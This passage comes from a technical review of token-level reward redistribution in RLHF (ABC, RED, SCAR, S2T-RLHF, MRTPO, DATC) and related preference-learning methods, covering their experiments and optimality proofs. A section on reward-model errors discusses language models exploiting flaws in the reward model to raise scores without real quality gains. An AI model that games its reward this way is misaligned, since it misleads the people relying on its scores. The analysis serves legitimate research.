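RED's shares are Markovian in text generation, although Li and colleagues describe them as non-Markovian, like RUDDER's, because each share depends on the previous state as well as the current one. The state in text generation is the prompt plus every token written so far, so it contains its own history, and adding the chosen token gives the next state exactly. Both scores in RED's subtraction are therefore functions of the current state and action.

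ABC's and SCAR's shares depend on how the response ends. If the language model stops after the sound advice, the final score is 1.5 and all three rules give the sound advice 1.5. If the model then adds the dangerous part, RED still gives the sound advice 1.5, but SCAR gives it 1.25 and ABC only 0.2. The state and action are identical in both cases, so no Markovian reward could produce both values. All three papers offer proofs that these rules keep the best policy, and this difference matters for those proofs.

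### Scoring text that is unfinished or has gaps

RED and SCAR rely on scores for texts that the reward model was never trained on. The Bradley–Terry loss compares complete responses, so it constrains only the output at the last token. The scoring layer may still produce sensible values in the middle of a response, because the internal states there are similar to those at the end. In an example from Li and colleagues, the question is whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the opening "Yes" of the response gets the largest share of the score.

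But a partial response can also score low because it is unfinished. If annotators tended to reject responses that broke off, the reward model may have learned to score any text without a proper ending low, and RED would then credit the closing words for finishing the sentence.

SCAR's gapped texts are further from ordinary responses. Removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and removing a verb can make the sentence meaningless. Cao and colleagues write that the value of a set of pieces should ideally be the average score when the language model fills in the rest, but they leave the rest blank as a practical approximation. They also point out that some reward functions, such as a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, can't score partial text.

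SCAR can still produce plausible results. In one example, a film review says that some scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a powerful and moving story. SCAR gives "disturbing to sit through" a total of −3.2 and "moving" +4.0. ABC, which uses the reward model's last-layer attention, puts a large share on the final full stop and almost nothing on the earlier words. Earlier layers have already passed information between words, so the full stop may hold a summary of the sentence by the last layer. Last-layer attention can therefore fall on the full stop rather than on the words that supplied the information.

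To check RED's shares, Li and colleagues asked 20 people to judge whether the shares on the most important words were reasonable in ten responses each. The participants accepted 97 percent. They weren't shown random shares or shares from another rule for comparison, so it is hard to tell how demanding they were. In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to every token's share, with the same standard deviation as the shares, and corrected the total at the last token. RED still reached a higher reward than plain PPO, so its advantage doesn't seem to require accurate shares.

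A more direct check would be to sample many completions from a given point in the response, score them all and compare their average score with the partial score, as Ielanskyi and colleagues did for reasoning traces.

### ABC's own experiments

Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks. A small GPT-2 model learned to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to give helpful replies. The methods they compared differed only in how they divided the reward among the tokens.

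On film reviews, over ten runs, ABC reached plain PPO's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. Its average reward during training was 8.32, versus 7.21 for plain PPO. The gain was smaller on summaries (9.18 versus 9.03). It was clear on replies (6.55 versus 5.78), though a uniform control came close to ABC there.

The researchers then compared the models using AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges two responses to the same instruction. The judge chose the ABC-trained model's response over the plain PPO model's 69.3 percent of the time, with a margin of 1.6 points. This win rate is better evidence of quality than the reward, because the judge is independent of the reward model used in training. Chan and colleagues suggest that the critic explains part of the gain, since its prediction error was much lower with ABC.

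Plain PPO also became unstable when the film reviews had to be longer. At 90 tokens or more, some of its runs found a good policy and then lost it, while every method that gave a reward at each token remained stable. The experiments did not include a wide search for better settings, which might have kept plain PPO stable.

### RED against ABC and plain PPO

Li and colleagues' results were much less favourable to ABC. They trained several 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on Nectar, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 had ranked, and on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation data. The table shows the average test score from the reward model. Scores in different rows aren't comparable.

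| Data and base model | Plain PPO | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |

RED had the highest score in every row, although its lead on TL;DR with LLaMA is negligible. With a third base model, Qwen2.5, RED also beat plain PPO, by a small margin on Nectar (4.50 versus 4.16) and a large one on TL;DR (1.67 versus 0.62). ABC scored below plain PPO in all four rows, and on Nectar with LLaMA3 it scored slightly below the model before reinforcement learning (2.513).

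Li and colleagues think attention weights fail to capture which tokens the reward model's score depends on. The same-sign problem may also have hurt ABC with LLaMA on Nectar, where the starting model's average score was −1.85. ABC would at first have penalised every token it attended to in most responses, and penalised the most important ones hardest. But ABC also fell behind with LLaMA3, where the starting average was positive, so the same-sign problem can't be the whole explanation.

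GPT-4's judgments were less one-sided. On TL;DR with LLaMA, it chose ABC's summaries over the starting model's in 60.5 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for plain PPO and 65.5 percent for RED. With LLaMA3, the three methods were within half a point of each other. Most of the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, so gaps of a few points mean little. In a study of 20 people, who could choose more than one answer, participants chose RED's answers on Nectar 42 percent of the time, plain PPO's 23.5 percent and the starting model's 20 percent.

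We can't tell from the two papers whether ABC improves on plain PPO, because their models, data and training settings all differ. For instance, Chan and colleagues trained only small adapter layers on their larger models. Each team was also promoting its own method.

### SCAR's results

Cao and colleagues used the same three kinds of task, with five runs of each method.

| Task | Plain PPO | Uniform control | SCAR |
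|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful replies | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR's summaries beat plain PPO's in 61.2 percent of comparisons judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ABC's in 60.3 percent. On helpful replies, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SCAR beat plain PPO in 56.3 percent of comparisons and ABC in 54.9 percent. SCAR's margins over ABC and plain PPO are nearly the same, which suggests that ABC and plain PPO were about equally good in this setting.

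SCAR's extra computation offsets some of its gain. On the summarisation task, its token version fell behind ABC per GPU hour, while its phrase version stayed ahead of all the competing methods. Cao and colleagues based this comparison on one run per method.

### S2T-RLHF: sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, question the assumption behind all of these methods that dividing the score more finely helps. People usually judge a response by its claims, tone and relevance, which are properties of sentences. A reward model's score is also noisy, and they argue that dividing it very finely can turn its errors into strong signals on individual tokens.

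Their method first divides the score among sentences. It deletes one word from a sentence, preferably a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, rescores the whole response, and records how the score and the sentence's numerical representation change, repeating this up to three times per sentence. A regression on these changes estimates a direction in which the sentence influences the score. A procedure based on Nash bargaining, another rule for dividing a joint gain, then converts the estimates into positive sentence shares that add up to 1. Finally, a small network trained alongside the language model divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

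Each text that the reward model scores is missing only one word, which largely avoids the problem of partial text. But removing a word measures something different from removing a sentence. A dangerous recommendation usually remains dangerous without one of its adjectives, so the score might hardly change. Three deletions are also very little data for estimating a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

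In practice, PPO doesn't receive the shares as rewards. The method multiplies the advantage of the whole response, meaning how much better it scored than expected, by a factor for each token:

(1 − λ) + λ × (token's weight / average weight),

with limits on the ratio. If λ is 0.5, a token with twice the average weight gets 1.5 times the advantage, and a token with a weight of zero still gets half of it. The factor is never negative. If the answer about the drain scored better than expected, training would reinforce both the sound and the dangerous advice. S2T-RLHF thus gives up negative credit within a response in return for limits on how far any token can deviate from equal credit.

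In two additional tests, GPT-4o mini compared S2T-RLHF's responses with those of three other methods. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that S2T-RLHF won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 58.1 to 28.4 | 56.8 to 29.8 |
| ABC | 50.9 to 31.8 | 50.9 to 31.5 |
| SCAR | 45.6 to 35.3 | 46.3 to 35.6 |

S2T-RLHF's margin was smallest against SCAR and largest against plain PPO, which indirectly favours ABC over plain PPO, contrary to Li and colleagues. With a 9-billion-parameter model and a reward model as the judge, S2T-RLHF beat plain PPO on all five datasets but lost to ABC on two and to SCAR on one.

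The evidence that S2T-RLHF makes training more stable is less clear. The training objective fluctuated least with S2T-RLHF, but the reported spread was larger than the average for every method. Late in training, the model trained with S2T-RLHF had moved further from its starting point than the one trained with plain PPO, and its reward scores varied more within each batch. S2T-RLHF took 21.2 seconds per step, compared with 11.7 for plain PPO, 13.2 for ABC and 27.0 for SCAR.

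### Relevance weights for several rewards

Training often combines several rewards, and one response can do well on some and badly on others. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward separately among the response's tokens. Its method, MRTPO, uses rewards from programs that check the response, rather than from a reward model fitted to preference labels. A database query, for example, gets one reward for the right format, one for running without an error and one for returning the right result.

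To find the tokens relevant to one reward, the language model reads its finished response twice. The first time, its prompt contains the information behind every check, such as the error message and a correct query. The second time, the prompt leaves out the information for that one reward. If this changes the model's predicted probabilities at a token, the token is relevant to the reward. With q for the size of the change and q̄ for its average over the response, the token's weight is

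w = (1 − β) + β × q/q̄.

The weights average 1, and none falls below 1 − β. This minimum lets every reward affect every token, in case the relevance measure misses something important.

Suppose β is 0.5, and a response has an advantage of +1 for format and −1 for its result. A formatting tag has three times the average relevance to format and none to the result, so its weights are 2 for format and 0.5 for the result, and its combined advantage is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. For a wrong table name the weights are reversed, and the combined advantage is −1.5. With equal shares, the two rewards would cancel at both tokens. The method can reward one part of a response and penalise another, even though all the weights are positive, because the signs come from separate rewards, which a reward model with a single score doesn't provide.

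MRTPO's average accuracy on database queries was 68.6 percent with a 3-billion-parameter model and 73.2 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately but gives every token an equal share, reached 67.3 and 71.6 percent. On instruction-following tests with many constraints, the average gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points. The gains are modest, and the smallest is within the variation between runs.

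### Easier optimisation and errors in the reward model

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Chan and colleagues warn that ABC could worsen this problem because it makes the score easier to maximise. They saw no more over-optimisation than with plain PPO, but say they did not explore the question fully.

Later results allow a rough check on whether a gain in score reflects real quality. If it does, an independent judge should prefer the new responses about as often as the gain implies under the Bradley–Terry model. The table compares these two rates, with plain PPO as the baseline, and excludes ties where the papers report them.

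| Comparison with plain PPO | Gain in average score | Implied preference | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED, Nectar, LLaMA | 2.02 | 88% | 63% |
| RED, Nectar, LLaMA3 | 1.66 | 84% | 59% |
| SCAR, summaries | 2.75 | 94% | 61% |
| SCAR, helpful replies | 0.38 | 59% | 56% |

The judges preferred the redistributed versions every time, so some of the improvement is real. But where the score rose most, their preference was far weaker than the score implies. This could be because training exploited errors in the reward model, because noise in the judges pulled their preferences towards 50 percent, or because averages hide variation between prompts. The comparison also can't show whether redistribution leads to more exploitation than plain PPO at the same score. Testing that would require training models both ways to equal scores and having people or an independent judge compare the results.

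Li and colleagues found that models with higher rewards had generally moved further from the original model. A possible drawback appeared when they trained LLaMA with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, using RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Adding RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the harm score rose from 0.85 to 2.05 and the proportion of safe responses fell from 44 to 37 percent. With PPO, RED increased the proportion of safe responses in three of four comparisons and left it almost unchanged in the other.

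Chen and colleagues report a different kind of failure. In a single run with a learning rate of 0.00001, about three times their usual one, the models trained with ABC and SCAR kept moving away from the original model while their reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. This didn't happen with S2T-RLHF. The falling reward suggests unstable training rather than exploitation of the reward model. The learning rate alone doesn't explain it, since Chan and colleagues trained ABC on other models at a higher rate, 0.0000141, without a similar collapse.

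## When redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged

The ABC, RED and SCAR papers each give a proof that dividing the reward model's score among the tokens doesn't change the best policy, meaning the one with the highest expected return. Without discounting, this conclusion is correct for all three methods, although ABC's proof is faulty. But an algorithm such as PPO can still learn to prefer the wrong action, because it doesn't compare complete returns when it updates a token.

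### Return equivalence

Take two ways of assigning rewards in the same environment, and write G(τ) and G′(τ) for the returns they give to a complete trajectory τ. The policy and the environment determine how likely each trajectory is, and the rewards have no influence on this. With p(τ | π) for the probability of τ under policy π, the expected return is

J(π) = Σ p(τ | π) G(τ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories. If G′(τ) = G(τ) for every trajectory, swapping one for the other changes no term in the sum, so every policy keeps its expected return. The two assignments then rank all policies in the same order and have the same best ones.

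Arjona-Medina and colleagues call such assignments strictly return-equivalent and prove the result in essentially this way. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves it for agents that see only part of the state. Because the ranking covers every policy, it also holds among the policies a particular neural network can represent.

The argument holds however each segment's total is divided among its steps, even if the division is very poor. Suppose a rule gives the four steps of the successful robot-arm segment −10, 0, 0 and 14, and those of the hovering segment −10, 0, 0 and 10. The totals are still 4 and 0, so finishing the task is still better than hovering.

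The expected returns can also change, as long as their order stays the same. Adding a constant to all of them or doubling them leaves the best policy unchanged, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues extend the result to any strictly monotonic function of the expected return. The function must be increasing, since a decreasing one would reverse the ranking. It must also apply to the expected return, not to each trajectory's return. For example, a policy that always earns 4 is better than one that earns 0 or 6 with equal probability, because the second averages 3. But if every return is squared, the averages become 16 and 18, and the second policy ranks higher.

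### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a related result in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. An agent can't collect extra reward by moving back and forth, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

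The agent has no control over the starting state, so Φ(s₀) doesn't affect which policy is best, but the potential of the final state can. Suppose γ is 1, and the potential is 0 at the start, 3 while the arm holds the object and 1 when the object lies at the goal. An arm that grasps the object and holds it until time runs out has a true return of 3, and one that finishes the task has 4. Shaping adds 3 to the first return and 1 to the second, so holding the object now has a higher return than finishing the task, 6 against 5. The usual remedy is to set the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, whatever the final state.

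Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that adding one start state and one final state always makes this possible. They also suggest subtracting a constant from the potential so that the additions sum to zero. The constant depends on the first and last potentials, so this method works only if each is the same in every episode. Calculating the constant also requires dividing by 1 − γ^T, which is zero when γ is 1.

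When the final potential is 0, shaping is a special case of return equivalence, apart from the constant Φ(s₀). From any state s onwards, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does, so the Q-value of every action in s changes by the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of whole policies and also the ranking of actions in each state, which return equivalence alone does not guarantee.

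### ABC's proof

Chan and colleagues present ABC as potential-based shaping. Their potential for a partial response is the final score multiplied by the sum of the attention weights on the tokens so far. Each new token raises this potential by that token's share of the score, as the theorem requires.

But the final score and the attention weights come from the finished response, so this potential isn't a function of the current state. In the drain-cleaning example, the potential after the sound advice would have to be 1.5 if the response stops there and 0.2 if the dangerous advice follows. Chan and colleagues define the score as that of the response the model would go on to write. This score has a single value if the model always picks its most likely token, but it still changes as the model learns. It also changes whenever the model picks a different token, so the potential rises by the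 right amount only along the path the model would have taken, while the theorem has to cover comparisons with the other paths.

The same algebra would work for any other number attached to the finished response. For example, a rule could divide −2R, where R is the response's score, among the tokens in proportion to attention and add these shares to the original reward. Chan and colleagues' argument would imply that the best policy stays the same, but each response's total reward would be R − 2R = −R, so the worst response would become the best.

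In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) use the same construction for teams of agents and wrongly conclude that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Their method divides the team's reward among agents and time steps, then adds each agent's shares to the original reward. An agent's shares add up to a fraction of the team's reward that varies between trajectories. Suppose one plan earns the team 10, of which an agent's shares total 30 percent, and another earns 8, of which they total 80 percent. The agent then receives 10 + 3 = 13 under the first plan and 8 + 6.4 = 14.4 under the second, so it prefers the plan that is worse for the team.

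Return equivalence is a sounder justification for ABC. ABC's shares add up to R, so every response keeps the same return if the shares replace the original reward.

In the version that their proof covers, the shares come on top of the original reward, so the total is 2R. Doubling every score doesn't change which policy has the highest expected score, but it does change the balance with the KL penalty. With λ for the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

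π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π_ref the original language model, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two responses that the original model finds equally likely, with scores that differ by 0.2. If λ is 0.2, the best policy makes the better response about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With doubled scores it is 7.4 times as likely, the same as if λ had been halved.

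The mixture that Chan and colleagues use in practice avoids this by giving the shares a weight of β and the original reward a weight of 1 − β, so the total is βR + (1 − β)R = R. They extend their guarantee to every β except 1, because at β = 1 no original reward remains for shaping to add to. Return equivalence also covers β = 1.

### RED and SCAR

RED's shares leave out the score of the prompt alone, so they aren't strictly return-equivalent to the original reward, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. But the language model doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. This also holds with a KL penalty, because subtracting a constant from every score for a prompt changes the numerator and Z(x) in the formula above by the same factor.

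RED is also potential-based shaping. Its potential is the score of the partial response, which depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far, and it is 0 once the response ends.

| | Sound advice | Dangerous advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Addition from shaping | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| RED's share | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The response ends after the dangerous advice, so the potential drops from 1.5 to 0. Adding this change of −1.5 to the original reward of 0.5 gives −1.0.

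Li and colleagues also apply the formula for the best policy one token at a time, with the token's share in place of the full score, to argue that DPO implicitly redistributes reward. RED's guarantee doesn't need this step. The token-level formula leaves out later tokens' shares, so it undervalues an opening that lowers the partial score but leads to a better answer. Li and colleagues also write the normalising constant as if it depended only on the prompt, but it also depends on the tokens written so far, so it generally doesn't cancel when two different responses are compared.

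Cao and colleagues say they prove by potential-based shaping that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged, but they never construct a potential. None exists in general, because SCAR's shares, like ABC's, depend on how the response ends. Cao and colleagues do prove return equivalence, since the shares add up to R and any mixture of the shares and the original reward therefore also totals R. This proof is correct for undiscounted returns.

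### When later tokens change earlier shares

Return equivalence compares policies by their complete returns, but PPO evaluates each token using only the rewards from that point on. Ignoring earlier rewards is normally safe because an action can't change them. With ABC and SCAR, however, later tokens change the share of the reward assigned to earlier ones.

Suppose the language model has written the sound advice and can either stop or add the dangerous part. The table shows the rewards still to come for each choice, assuming the token that ends the response gets no share of the score. The last two columns repeat the calculation with 2 added to every score. These shifted scores fit the preference labels equally well.

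| Reward rule | Stop | Continue | Stop, scores + 2 | Continue, scores + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score at the end | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| RED | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| SCAR | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| ABC | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Stopping is better by 1.0 under the original score, and RED preserves this difference exactly. Under ABC, PPO would learn to continue. The added dangerous part receives 0.3 and lowers the sound advice's share from 1.5 to 0.2, but PPO doesn't include that loss when evaluating the decision to continue. SCAR leads to the right choice with the first set of scores and the wrong one with the second. A better critic wouldn't help, because it makes one prediction for the shared prefix, and PPO subtracts that same prediction from both options.

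Mixing in the original reward can correct the error. With the first set of scores, ABC favours stopping when the shares' weight is below about 0.77. An algorithm that credited every token with the whole response's return would also choose correctly, but then dividing the score would make no difference.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if a step's expected share depends only on what has happened up to that step. They note that look-ahead advice, a form of shaping that uses the agent's next action, isn't causal and so can't directly guide the choice of action. The papers on ABC and SCAR don't discuss this problem, and their experiments don't measure how often it affects real responses. The problem might have contributed to ABC's poor results in Li and colleagues' experiments.

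### Discounting

These guarantees assume that a reward counts equally whenever it arrives. Cao and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 in all their experiments, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume the same for their learning algorithms. Work on robot control often uses a factor such as 0.99, so moving a reward to an earlier step makes it worth more.

Suppose two trajectories have returns of 10 and 8, and each originally receives its full return after 50 steps. A redistribution leaves the 10 in place and moves the 8 to the first step.

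| | Return | Value if paid after 50 steps | Value after redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trajectory | 10 | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| Second trajectory | 8 | 4.84 | 7.92 |

The undiscounted returns haven't changed, but the agent now prefers the second trajectory. To keep the discounted return the same, the method has to multiply a reward by γ^k when it moves the reward k steps earlier. In the example, the 8 should shrink to about 4.89 when it moves 49 steps earlier, which keeps its discounted value at 4.84.

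When Wang and colleagues delay a reward by k steps, they apply the opposite correction and divide it by γ^k. With their discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives 8 steps late has to be 2.3 times as large. Potential-based shaping needs no separate correction because its formula already includes γ. RED's plain subtraction matches that formula only when γ is 1.

### The same best policy but different training results

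Even when redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged, training may not find it. In the robot-arm example with shares of −10, 0, 0 and 14, temporal-difference learning lowers the estimated value of approaching the object well before the 14 propagates back from the last step. The agent may stop approaching the object and never discover that the later reward makes up for the loss.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much the timing of rewards alone can affect performance. In one task, the agent sees a random number at each of 256 steps and has to say which of eight intervals contains it. Delaying the reward doesn't change the right answers, but PPO performed worse as the delay grew. The decline didn't appear consistently on a pole-balancing task.

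In Cao and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the best policy was also the same under each reward rule, yet SCAR's average score was far higher than plain PPO's, with ABC's in between. These scores exclude the KL penalty, but they would still have been about equal if every method had found the best policy.

Li and colleagues list guaranteed convergence among RED's advantages, under conditions that include a learning rate that shrinks over time. But convergence only means that training settles at a stable point, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that such points may not be optimal policies.

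Li and colleagues prove that shaping leaves each action's advantage unchanged, so with an exact critic PPO would make the same updates with or without RED. RED's gains must therefore come from how it interacts with an imperfect critic, or from practical details such as reward scaling.

### Why the score has to be fixed first

All of these results assume that the score already exists when a method divides it. ABC, RED and SCAR meet this condition because they divide the score after the reward model has finished training. The score can still be wrong, and the policy that best exploits its errors then remains optimal after redistribution.

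When people keep labelling new behaviour during training, as in PEBBLE, the guarantee applies separately to each version of the reward model. Redistribution can still affect later versions, because a policy that learns differently produces different segments for people to compare.

The condition fails when the division helps determine the reward model. Hindsight PRIOR's targets add up to the predicted return, but training the reward model towards them can change the returns it predicts for other trajectories. In SPW, the importance weights help determine which reward functions fit the labels. Neither method starts with a fixed set of returns to preserve, so we can't use return equivalence to show that either method keeps the best policy.

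## How much of the faster learning comes from where credit is placed

A method that divides credit unevenly can speed up learning in three ways. It can give the policy a reward at more steps, so that training doesn't have to carry one late reward back to all the earlier steps. It can make the rewards less noisy and reduce how much they vary between neighbouring steps. It can also place credit on the steps that mattered, which is the only one of the three that requires the importance weights to be right.

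A uniform control helps isolate the effect of placement by dividing the same total reward equally among the steps. The policy still gets a reward at every step, and the rewards are as smooth as they can be. If the uneven version learns faster than this control, having rewards at more steps can't explain the difference.

Both versions must also assign the same total credit, because otherwise one may simply make larger updates. *ARCA* (2026), a method for weighting the tokens of a response, makes the weights add up to 1 for this reason. But uneven weights can still produce larger updates. If the gradients at each step have equal length and point in unrelated directions, the length of the combined update is proportional to √(Σw²). This value is 0.5 for four equal weights and 0.6, or 20 percent more, for weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. A stricter control shuffles the uneven weights among the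 steps, so that only their placement changes.

### Hindsight PRIOR with equal shares

PEBBLE's reward model already gives a reward at every step, so Hindsight PRIOR's advantage over it can't come from rewarding more steps. To test the effect of smoothing, Verma and Metcalf replaced Hindsight PRIOR's attention weights with equal ones. With equal weights, each step's target is the segment's average predicted reward, and the extra loss equals the variance of the predicted rewards within the segment.

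This version learned about as fast as PEBBLE, and slightly faster on some tasks, but more slowly than the version with attention weights. Smoothing alone therefore seems to explain little of the gain. However, the control penalises every difference between steps, including correct ones. Verma and Metcalf list one strength for this penalty on each benchmark, and a weaker one might have worked better. A similar penalty in RRD helped on most tasks.

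Another ablation tested whether the gain came from learning how the environment behaves. Verma and Metcalf dropped the attention targets and added a bisimulation loss to shape how the reward model represents states. The loss trains the distance between two states' representations to equal the difference in their rewards plus γ times the distance between the representations of the states that follow. This version did marginally better than PEBBLE but worse than Hindsight PRIOR. Knowledge of the dynamics may therefore account for part of the gain, but we can't say how much, because the two methods use that knowledge in very different ways.

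The reward model failed to learn when trained almost entirely on the attention targets. This shows that the method needs preference labels, but not that the attention weights are in the right places.

### The "amplified" attention weights

Verma and Metcalf also tried to make the attention weights more uneven by rescaling them in each segment to run from 0 to 1, then applying a softmax. Performance stayed about the same, and they concluded that the method doesn't need to discourage equal shares explicitly.

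But this procedure can make the weights more equal. The exponentials of 0 and 1 are 1 and 2.72, so no step can get more than 2.72 times the weight of another.

| | Approach | Grasp | Carry | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention weight | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the softmax | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Here the grasp originally has five times the weight of the approach, but only 2.72 times its weight after "amplification". This flattening is stronger in the 50-step segments of the main experiments, where the softmax can't give any step more than 5.3 percent of the total weight. A step that originally had half of the attention would lose about nine tenths of its weight.

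The procedure increases the contrast between weights only if the largest was originally less than 2.72 times the smallest. Verma and Metcalf don't report how uneven the weights usually were. If the softmax flattened them, giving the right steps somewhat more weight may be enough, but if they were nearly equal to begin with, the result means that a stronger contrast didn't help. In either case the steps keep the same ranking by weight, so the test can't show whether that ranking matters.

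### Equal shares in language-model training

Plain PPO applies the reward model's score at the last token, so much of the gain could come from giving rewards at more steps. Chan and colleagues compared ABC with both equal shares and plain PPO. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Task | Plain PPO | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
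| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Helpful replies | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

On helpful replies, equal shares of credit produced about 86 percent of ABC's gain without any information about which tokens mattered. On film reviews, equal shares did worse than plain PPO, so ABC's gain there must depend on its uneven shares. The differences on summaries are too small to interpret.

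In another test on film reviews, Chan and colleagues took the weights from the attention of the language model being trained instead of the reward model's. The average reward was slightly higher than with equal shares but about the same as with plain PPO. Uneven weights alone therefore weren't enough to beat plain PPO, and the reward model's attention seems to have contributed useful information. The average reward rose steadily as they moved more of the score from the last token to ABC's shares.

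Equal shares also avoided the instability of plain PPO on long film reviews. Chan and colleagues tested review lengths from 20–30 to 140–160 tokens, and runs with equal shares got higher rewards on long reviews than on short ones. On long reviews, the plain PPO runs that didn't collapse did about as well as plain PPO did on short ones. The stability must come from giving rewards at more steps or from smoothing, since equal shares contain no information about where credit belongs.

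One likely reason is that PPO usually shrinks a reward's direct influence with each token back from it, as eligibility traces do. With a typical factor of 0.95 per token, a reward at the end has 0.6 percent of its direct influence 100 tokens earlier. The critic has to supply the rest of the learning signal, and its predictions are poor early in training.

Equal shares aren't a neutral control, however, because later tokens change the shares of earlier ones. Suppose a 100-token response scores 2, and another 100 tokens would leave the score unchanged. Stopping brings no further reward, but continuing brings 100 shares of 0.01, or 1 in total. The first 100 tokens lose the same amount, but PPO doesn't count that loss against the choice to continue. Equal shares can therefore encourage padding when scores are positive and early stopping when they are negative.

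Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code to repeat the comparison on film reviews and helpful replies, and found the opposite pattern, with equal shares beating plain PPO on film reviews and losing to it on replies. They measured scores after training instead of the average score during training, which could explain some of the disagreement. Still, the 86 percent figure doesn't hold in other set-ups.

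They had difficulty reproducing the summarisation results, so they switched to a different implementation and a smaller model. In that setup, equal shares improved on plain PPO by only 0.08, while SCAR improved on it by 2.75. Almost all of SCAR's gain on that task therefore required uneven shares.

### The temperature in SPW

SPW can serve as its own uniform-weight control, because its weights become equal as the temperature τ goes to infinity. Gao and colleagues tried five temperatures with 200 labels. The table shows the weights that each temperature would give the robot-arm segment with distances of 2, 0, 1 and 0.5 from the demonstration.

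| Temperature | Approach | Grasp | Carry | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Infinite | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Success rates were highest at a temperature of 0.7, fell as the temperature rose, and were clearly lowest with equal weights. This test is fairer than comparing SPW with the plain sum because the weights add up to 1 at every temperature. The reward model also gives a reward at every step in each version, so differences in how many steps get a reward can't explain the result.

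The synthetic labels weight every step equally, so SPW can't have gained by matching the labeller's weights. It seems more likely that in Meta-World the steps closest to an expert's behaviour often have high rewards, so the demonstration reveals part of the reward function. Researchers would need human labels and a version with equal weights to test whether unequal weights also match what people attend to. Gao and colleagues' human test had no equal-weight version.

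### Shuffled and random weights

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the shuffled control in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*. Their method, DATC, adds token weights to GRPO. For each token, DATC uses the gradient of a fixed reward model to estimate whether GRPO's update would raise or lower the reward model's score, and gives more weight to updates that should raise it. The weights average 1 and stay between 0.25 and 4.

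The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last two columns give the percentage of comparisons won against reference responses. Arena-Hard uses difficult questions from real users.

| Weights | Reward model's score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 10.87 | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| DATC, shuffled within each response | 10.73 | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6 | 39.3 |

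Shuffling removed the entire gain, so DATC's advantage here depends on matching the weights to the right tokens. In another ablation, Hu and colleagues kept the size of the gradients but ignored their direction, and the score fell from 3.75 at the start of training to −4.02. Systematically crediting the wrong tokens can thus do far more harm than crediting tokens at random.

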